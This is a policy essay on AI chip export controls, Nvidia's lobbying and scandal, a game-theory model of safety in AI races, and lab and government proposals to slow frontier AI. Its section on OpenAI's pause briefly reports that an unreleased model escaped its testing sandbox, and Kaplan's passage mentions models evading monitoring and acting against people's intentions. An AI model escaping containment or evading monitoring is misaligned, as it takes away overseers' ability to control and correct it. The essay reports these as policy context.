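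So the government acted well before the commercial boom, at considerable cost to an American company, and on something that does affect the pace of AI. None of Washington's reactions to chatbots and hacking models had all three of these features. The labs still had some part in it, because the officials, though thinking ahead, were extrapolating from what companies had built. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, and by 2021 policymakers were paying more attention to what such models could do.

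It is harder to say how much of the American lead in compute is due to the controls. In 2024 the gap in private AI investment was even wider than the gap in compute, so Chinese companies would probably have had fewer chips than American ones even without the controls. Smuggling is good evidence that the controls still restrict supply, because few people would take the risk for goods that were easy to buy legally. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with his company's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman (2026), *Jensen Huang hearing*).

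SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have reached China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, that is between 750,000 and a million chips, compared with the 160,000 needed for the imaginary training run. The smuggled chips are presumably scattered among many owners, who could not easily combine them for one run. Even so, if the estimate is anywhere near right, the controls have made chips more expensive and harder to get in China, but not scarce enough to stop frontier training.

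### Four years of reversals

The US government has not used its control over advanced chips consistently. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest rule, describes a long-term expansion of export controls "in fits and starts".

| Date | Decision in Washington | China's access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
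| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system in tiers | Tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Halt to sales of Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser on paper |
| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed again | Looser |
| December 2025 | Trump's promise to allow the more powerful H200, for 25 percent of the proceeds | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of H200 applications | Looser |
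| November 2026 | Licences for large-scale remote access, and for exports to five more countries | Tighter |

The H20 shows that American export rules could at least shape a product. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* describes it as a processor that Nvidia designed specifically to fit within the American limits. By restricting what Nvidia could sell, export officials in effect wrote part of the chip's specification.

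As of early December 2026, American companies could still apply to sell H200-class chips to China, but not chips from Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. The Commerce Department judges each application separately, subject to security and supply conditions. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which cites Reuters. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), the chips have to pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the government can collect a 25 percent tariff.

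The trade was therefore officially allowed. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. But on 17 November its acting chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping them. She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

Some of the chip shortage in China was Beijing's own choice. It had also been holding the chips back, because it wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology. Around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong in November while the authorities withheld approval for large-scale imports, and several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. A company with 10,000 would need almost four years to finish the imaginary training run, which all 600,000 could finish in 24 days in one well-connected cluster.

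Selling H200 chips to China now requires the consent of the American government, the Chinese government and Nvidia, so any of them can stop a sale. In general, chokepoints make it easy for many parties to slow AI down, but no single party can use one to speed it up without the others' cooperation.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese lab can use advanced chips without importing them, by renting them in Malaysia or Singapore and sending its data over the internet. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this practice with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,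 Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that the chips will be passed on.

The threshold for significant compute is low. The rule measures computing power as a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip like the one in the training example scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so 750 of them reach the threshold of 12 million. Those 750 chips would take more than fifty years to complete the training run in that example. Data centres that pool their resources count as one, so a cloud company can't avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several linked buildings.

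Providers that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or end the service. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, and suggests that Chinese labs may train at home and serve their users from abroad. The American rule may then give Beijing more control over those labs. A Chinese lab that trains in Malaysia is largely out of reach of Beijing's import permits and its preference for Chinese chips, but one that trains in China depends on which chips the government lets in.

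The rule also shows that "the state" isn't always one actor. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export office, said in its press release that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. By then, senators had accused the Commerce Department of lax enforcement, and the Senate Banking Committee later authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

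### Nvidia against Anthropic

Companies have also shaped chip policy, pushing it in opposite directions. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described an "entente strategy", crediting the idea to a draft from the research institute RAND. Allied countries would scale up AI quickly, deny their rivals key chips, and offer authoritarian states a share of the benefits if they became liberal democracies. Nvidia called export controls "misguided", and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on a podcast in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States. David Sacks preferred Chinese AI running on American chips to a policy that encouraged China to build its own chips.

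Each company's argument suits its business. If Chinese labs can't get chips, Anthropic gains because it competes with them, while Nvidia loses customers. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has also opposed stronger controls. Neither side is asking the government to direct American labs.

For a while Nvidia's lobbying against export limits succeeded. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months before Trump's government relaxed the rules on selling H200 chips to China. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, also persuaded Congress to drop the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting advanced chips to China. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, has said that Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight him.

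Nvidia's position weakened in November 2026, when Huang resigned over several affairs, one of them with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer that had come under investigation over chip smuggling. The board reinstated him 11 days later. He still had his friends in government. By his own account, Trump telephoned him twice in the interval, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them to China.

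But the scandal brought chip controls, previously a specialist subject, to public attention. PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) describes a debate over whether the United States was doing enough to keep its chips from China. At the December hearing, senators of both parties treated the matter as a national security issue (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nvidia promised to make companies that rent out its chips verify their users' identity and location, and said it would support efforts by Congress to limit chip transfers, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026).

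Just before the hearing, the committee's chairman cleared three bills, including the MATCH Act, to be added to the new defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for chips abroad. Congress had not yet passed any of them.

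The remote-access rule appeared within about a week of Huang's resignation, and officials can hardly have drafted it in that time, so the scandal does not fully explain the tougher policy. Nvidia's behaviour changed more clearly. It had successfully opposed the GAIN AI Act, but a year later it was offering to help Congress write limits on its own sales. Companies seem to have the most influence over chip policy when few voters are paying attention.

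### What could bring governments further in

Leaders increasingly see chips as a matter of national security, and so far this has mainly led to export rules. A larger shock could lead governments to decide who gets chips at home, which would give them much more influence over their countries' AI labs.

The most drastic case would be a blockade of Taiwan or a war over it. Labs could keep using their existing chips but would get few new ones. At the rate of growth in Gan's illustration, a lab that went a year without deliveries would have a quarter of the compute it had planned and would advance half as fast. China would lose less, because it already can't buy freely from TSMC. If American compute stood still while China's doubled every year, a seven-to-one lead would disappear in about 2.8 years.

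If a crisis cut off most chip shipments from Taiwan, the American armed forces, cloud companies and labs would all want chips from a stock that had nearly stopped growing. The president can already use the Defense Production Act to put government orders first, and would probably do so before Congress passed any new law. But the first signs would appear in the market, as insurers raised their prices for cargo from Taiwan and labs paid far above the usual rate for chips already in American warehouses. Customers would later hear that their deliveries were late because a government order had gone ahead of theirs.

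Rationing could also follow an ordinary shortage, and a mild one already exists. ABC News reports that memory manufacturers are shifting production towards AI, which leaves less for consumer electronics and pushes up prices. At present the companies decide which customers must wait. Politicians would have a strong motive to take over that decision if carmakers, hospitals or the Pentagon couldn't get parts. They would probably begin by asking chip companies and their customers to report their stocks and orders, as the Commerce Department did during the 2021 shortage.

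The next step might be a law that gives American buyers priority for advanced chips. Huang now accepts the principle, having testified that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. Such a law would ration chips between countries. Rationing them among American labs would go much further, because officials would have to choose between, say, OpenAI and Anthropic, and their choice would partly decide which company led.

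The effect of a rival's breakthrough would depend on how the rival achieved it. If a Chinese lab overtook the Americans with few chips, chip controls would look less useful, and Washington might care more about secrecy. If the lab used a huge cluster that nobody had noticed, Washington would probably want stricter controls and might pool its own labs' compute. Either breakthrough could lead to calls for compute licensing, which would require labs to get permission before starting training runs above a certain size. Of these measures, licensing would give a state the most direct control over the pace, because officials could block the training of a model as well as its release.

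The government would probably start by requiring companies to report their clusters and planned training runs. President Biden's order required reports for runs above 10^26 operations, a fifth of the hypothetical training run. Enforcement would be easier now because Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence that can track its processors for American government audits. Nvidia is requiring certain customers abroad to use it, to catch smugglers. Since the software can locate 160,000 chips in Malaysia, it could presumably do the same in Texas.

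Chinese self-sufficiency in chips would come more slowly than any of these shocks. It would end Washington's hold over Chinese labs and strengthen Beijing's, since every chip would come from a company that the party could instruct. A Chinese lab training its best model entirely on domestic chips without falling further behind would be better evidence of self-sufficiency than a Huawei announcement about a new processor. So would a collapse in the price of smuggled Nvidia chips. Washington could no longer slow China by refusing to sell chips, so it would have more reason to put public money into American production, and might ask for shares in return.

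In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, which designs and makes chips in the United States. According to Intel's announcement, the government paid the $8.9 billion price with grants it had awarded but not yet paid out. It got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5 percent if Intel gives up majority control of its factories, which suggests that the government wanted to keep an American manufacturer in business.

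After a Taiwan crisis, Intel's plants would be among the few outside Taiwan that could make advanced chips. A government with a stake in Intel and the power to issue priority orders could then decide whose designs those plants made first. Washington's stake gives it no say over what AI labs train, however, and Intel is well behind Nvidia in AI processors and behind TSMC in making chips for other companies.

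### Slowing a rival without directing a lab

Four years of export controls have not given Washington any authority over American training runs, which is the plainest objection to the chip argument. The controls may even have helped American labs go faster, because factory time and memory that don't go into chips for China can go into chips for American labs. The November rule also largely spares American companies. Buyers headquartered in the United States don't need the new licences in the five added countries, as long as the exporter reports the transaction.

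A state that can keep chips from a foreign lab could in principle keep them from its own, but it would need different legal powers and, above all, a reason to use them. Export controls let politicians act against a rival with little harm to most voters. Domestic rationing or licensing would hurt large American companies and perhaps the stock market, and opponents would say that it helped China. Washington could use the chip supply chain to control the pace of AI development at home, but it has used this power almost entirely on other countries.

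Controls may also become less effective if they encourage substitutes. Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that Washington may be giving Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese chipmakers an opening that subsidies never could, at Nvidia's expense. Huang makes roughly the same case for selling to China. The events of 2026 count against this otherwise reasonable argument. Washington relaxed the H200 rules in January, and Beijing responded by restricting imports to favour domestic chips. Beijing seems to want substitutes whether or not the Americans are willing to sell. Huang could answer that Beijing learned from the 2022 controls not to rely on American suppliers, and that a few months of easier rules could not change that.

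The effect of chip controls on the race depends on when AGI arrives, if it does. Dan Wang expects Chinese substitutes to need at least another decade, which would be too late to affect who gets there first if superintelligence is only three to five years away. If it takes twenty years, the controls will have slowed China's labs early on and may have helped create a Chinese chip industry that no foreign government can cut off.

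## Who could slow the race

Export controls can slow a rival, but it is less clear who could slow the race as a whole. If governments withdrew from the race, the labs would very probably continue it. No government asked them to start, and private money pays for most of the work. Their chief executives also complain about the commercial pressure. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" and wrote that labs must improve their models more slowly.

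The effect of the labs holding back is harder to predict, because a competitor at home or abroad might carry on. How much a leader can hold back without losing its lead depends on how far ahead it is and how badly the others want to beat it.

### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI. Here e is the enmity between the teams, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

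Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by an amount d and chooses safety s. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, so on average

staying behind is worth s × (1 − e) = s − se

overtaking is worth just under s − d

Overtaking is the better choice if se is greater than d, or in other words if s is greater than d / e. The leader will therefore be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake:

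s = min(1, d / e)

Suppose two rival companies are separated by a lead of 0.05. Their owners want to win but could live with losing, so enmity is 0.4. The leader's safety is 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125, and the probability of disaster is 87.5 percent. Now suppose two rival states are separated by a lead of 0.3, and each thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster, so enmity is 1. The leader's safety is 0.3, and the probability of disaster is 70 percent. The companies are much less hostile than the states, but their race is more dangerous because it is closer.

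These numbers are made up, and fairly small changes reverse the result. If the leading company were 0.2 ahead, its safety would rise to 0.5 and the race between states would be more dangerous. If the leading state were only 0.1 ahead, the probability of disaster in its race would be 90 percent. The real gaps resemble the original example in that the leading companies are closer together than the leading states. OpenAI and Anthropic respond to each other's models within weeks, while American labs are probably six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. But nobody has measured enmity, or how much speed a lab gains by taking fewer precautions.

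### A national safety floor

Armstrong and colleagues do not include governments in their model, but it is easy to add one. Suppose both companies are American, a Chinese lab is 0.3 behind the leader, and the US government sets a minimum level of safety for American labs. Without the minimum, competition between the American companies pushes the leader's safety down to 0.125, although the Chinese lab would not have tried to overtake it at a safety level of 0.3. The American companies waste most of the country's lead competing with each other.

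A legal minimum safety level of 0.25 prevents this. The leader can raise its safety to 0.3, because its American rival would have to break the law to overtake it and the Chinese lab would gain nothing by trying. A minimum of 0.5 is too strict for one country to impose alone. The Chinese lab could then win with a safety level of about 0.2, and it would choose to do so because an American victory is worth nothing to it.

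| Minimum safety level | Winner | Winner's safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | American leader | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| 0.25 in the United States | American leader | 0.30 | 70% |
| 0.5 in the United States | Chinese lab | about 0.2 | about 80% |
| 0.5 in both countries | American leader | 0.55 | 45% |

On these assumptions, a government whose labs are ahead can make the race considerably safer without its rival's agreement. It needs agreement only for rules so strict that its labs would lose their lead if it adopted them alone.

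The percentages can't be used as forecasts, since the model has a single race with a single winner, while real labs release new AI systems every few months and can learn from one another's accidents. The teams in the model can't buy more chips or stop to negotiate. They also always give up speed when they add precautions, although some safety research makes real AI systems more useful. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that teams might know each other's capabilities only roughly, which would make the follower's decision less clear.

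They also found that information can make a race more dangerous. Suppose two teams have an enmity of 0.4 and each team's capability could be anything from 0 to 0.8. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both take every precaution. If both teams know both capabilities, the average probability of disaster is about 42 percent, because the lead is often small and the follower knows it. The labs' recent proposals could therefore increase the danger, because they require the labs to tell each other how far they have got.

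### Limits the labs have proposed

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wants labs to use perplexity as a common yardstick. He admits that publication would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thinks shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify this.

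Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the labs to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing one. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) writes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. They expect the labs to act, but they also want society to decide how far AI should surpass people. In September Altman had asked the UN Security Council for shared international standards.

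Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate, but he thought loss alone would make a poor limit because it misses what models learn from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which they practise tasks and receive rewards. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports his examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

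Kaplan also pointed out that a lab could easily make its loss look worse without weakening its model. A limit on pretraining could even increase the danger by pushing labs towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. He would also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

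OpenAI and Anthropic agree that there should be limits but disagree about what to measure. Neither thinks voluntary limits are enough. Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki called in a September essay for mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) sets out principles for legislation as well as steps Anthropic is taking voluntarily.

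Others doubt that the companies should have so much say. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point about commercial incentives but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when he made it. A limit that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader. Yet Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay when both were behind. They may have been sincerely worried, or they may have found it easy to welcome a proposal that didn't yet bind anyone.

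An agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the processor hours each job uses and whether the job contributes to more capable models. In their example, a lab cuts capabilities research from 66 percent of its compute to 20 percent. By Li Gan's square-root formula, the lab would then advance about 55 percent as fast as before. But if its total compute kept doubling every six months, the lab would return to its old speed in about ten months. An agreement that capped the share of compute spent on capabilities would therefore have to keep lowering the cap, or someone would also have to limit the supply of chips.

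Dean and Larsen concede that simple logs would not stop a company determined to cheat. They think stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a lab's total compute, a lab that reported using 20 percent could be using 26 percent, and would advance about 14 percent faster than it admitted. That error is tolerable if everyone is slowing down by nearly half, but perhaps not if a lead of a few weeks decides which company wins customers.

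### Can a company stop alone?

AI companies usually argue that they can't slow down because their rivals would overtake them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their position in July as a prisoner's dilemma and reports that Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, including Amodei and Pachocki, then asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case it became necessary. Some of the signatories could have slowed their own labs immediately.

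OpenAI did slow down the next month. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed environment for testing. According to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu Xiaojie, 2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold when some of the work resumed. OpenAI paused even though its revenue had grown by only 18 percent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, and investors were disappointed that it was not catching up with Anthropic.

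OpenAI's pause is evidence against the claim that a company can't stop alone, but it was short and partial. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, about two weeks after the announcement. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether a company has paused for safety or because a training run went badly, and some commenters at the time suspected the latter. OpenAI says it also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

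Safety also requires continuing resources. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20 percent to the compute used by the work it monitored. If a lab with a fixed amount of compute monitored all its research this way, it would advance about 9 percent more slowly by Gan's formula. That would be a serious disadvantage against a rival that skips the monitoring, but not nearly enough reason to leave the race.

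A lab that slows its research can recover part of the cost in the short run. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September, while Altman was discussing a joint pause with rivals, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of compute. A lab in that position could move chips from research to paying customers, but it would lose money later, once its competitors had better models.

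Anthropic went further in November. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that the company is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If Anthropic kept finishing models about 69 days apart, the interval between its autumn releases, a 14-day wait would leave about eight weeks to use each model on its successor. A 90-day wait would leave no time, so the legal wait would slow the feedback from AI to AI research much more than the voluntary one.

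Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 8 percent in the first hours after the announcement. At least that morning, investors did not punish a lab for slowing down. They may have hoped that Amodei's proposed laws would slow its competitors too. A better test will be whether Anthropic keeps to the delay when OpenAI next releases a stronger model.

In June, the government took Anthropic's Fable 5, the leader's best product, off the market for 19 days. The outage is weak evidence of how rivals respond when the leader is held back. OpenAI's planned launch of GPT-5.6 fell in the middle of it, but the model must have been in preparation for months, so the timing doesn't show that OpenAI was exploiting Anthropic's absence. The record is too thin to tell whether OpenAI, Google or Meta changed its training, prices or compute purchases. Even a complete record of those 19 days would reveal more about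 how rivals sell models than about how fast they build them.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, appealed instead to the labs' employees. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which he published on 8 October 2026, urged those who care about safety to quit. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a large departure could slow a lab without its directors' consent. But if mainly the cautious people quit, their former colleagues might take fewer precautions. And if employees left only the leading lab, its lead would shrink, which makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Bengio's appeal would work best if people left all the leading labs at about the same time.

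### Can a state stop without its rival?

A law could solve the companies' problem, because no American lab would have to stop while its American competitors carried on. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Reason*'s *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

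Congress had not passed the bill by early December. Parekh notes that the Democrats will control both houses from January, but President Trump could veto a ban, and Congress would need two thirds of each house to override him. Casar has named a narrower goal for the new Congress, a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Amodei's waiting period targets the same process. Casar wants to stop it and Amodei, a chief executive, wants to slow it, so the two could plausibly agree on a first law even if they disagree about superintelligence.

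Opponents would say that such a law lets China win the race. Amodei argues that if careful developers don't build AI, authoritarian powers will. This objection is strong against a permanent American ban that China does not join, but much weaker against a temporary slowdown, because the United States is ahead.

How long the United States could slow down without losing its lead depends on how fast the Chinese labs are moving. If they advance as quickly as American labs do now, a complete American halt would erase a lead of six to nine months in the same amount of time. If they advance only 38 percent as fast, as Gan's formula implies for a lab with a seventh of the compute, the lead would last 16 to 24 months. Chinese labs would also have no new American models to learn from, which might slow them further. A partial slowdown could last longer than a halt.

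Companies and states can both pause AI development on their own, but for very different lengths of time. OpenAI and Anthropic are so close that either could lose its position within weeks of pausing. The US government could probably hold back all American labs for at least several months before a Chinese lab caught up. The Chinese government has less freedom to pause because its labs are already behind, although it would give up little by slowing them if it really doesn't regard AGI as a national goal.

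For a longer slowdown, the American and Chinese governments would need an agreement, and they have made little progress towards one. Their officials held the first formal talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was useful, but it covers military use of AI and does not limit what labs may train. In autumn 2026 both governments were adding export controls. Each could suspect that the other's restraint was a trick, as the security dilemma would predict, unless inspectors could count chips and read computing records in both countries.

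Outlook Business reports that Pachocki wants governments and companies to cooperate because labs can't deal with the risks alone. He may be right about the long run, but this argument can also become an excuse for a lab to wait for the US government, and for the US government to wait for China, when each could slow down somewhat on its own.

Governments might also respond to restraint by taking over the work. They would have little need to if only one lab held back, because they could turn to others, as the Pentagon turned to OpenAI and other suppliers when Anthropic refused its terms. If every lab stopped voluntarily, a president who feared China could use the Defense Production Act to demand priority for government orders. But he could not make researchers who had stopped on principle come to work, and the government's own AI programmes have neither the staff nor the budget to replace them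 quickly. If Congress had imposed the pause, the government would need an exemption from that law.

A government takeover of the American labs seems unlikely in the first months of a pause. It would become more likely if Chinese labs kept going and began to catch up, because Washington could then justify a state project as the only way to stay ahead. The most dangerous moment might come late in the pause, when the American lead was nearly gone and both governments knew it.
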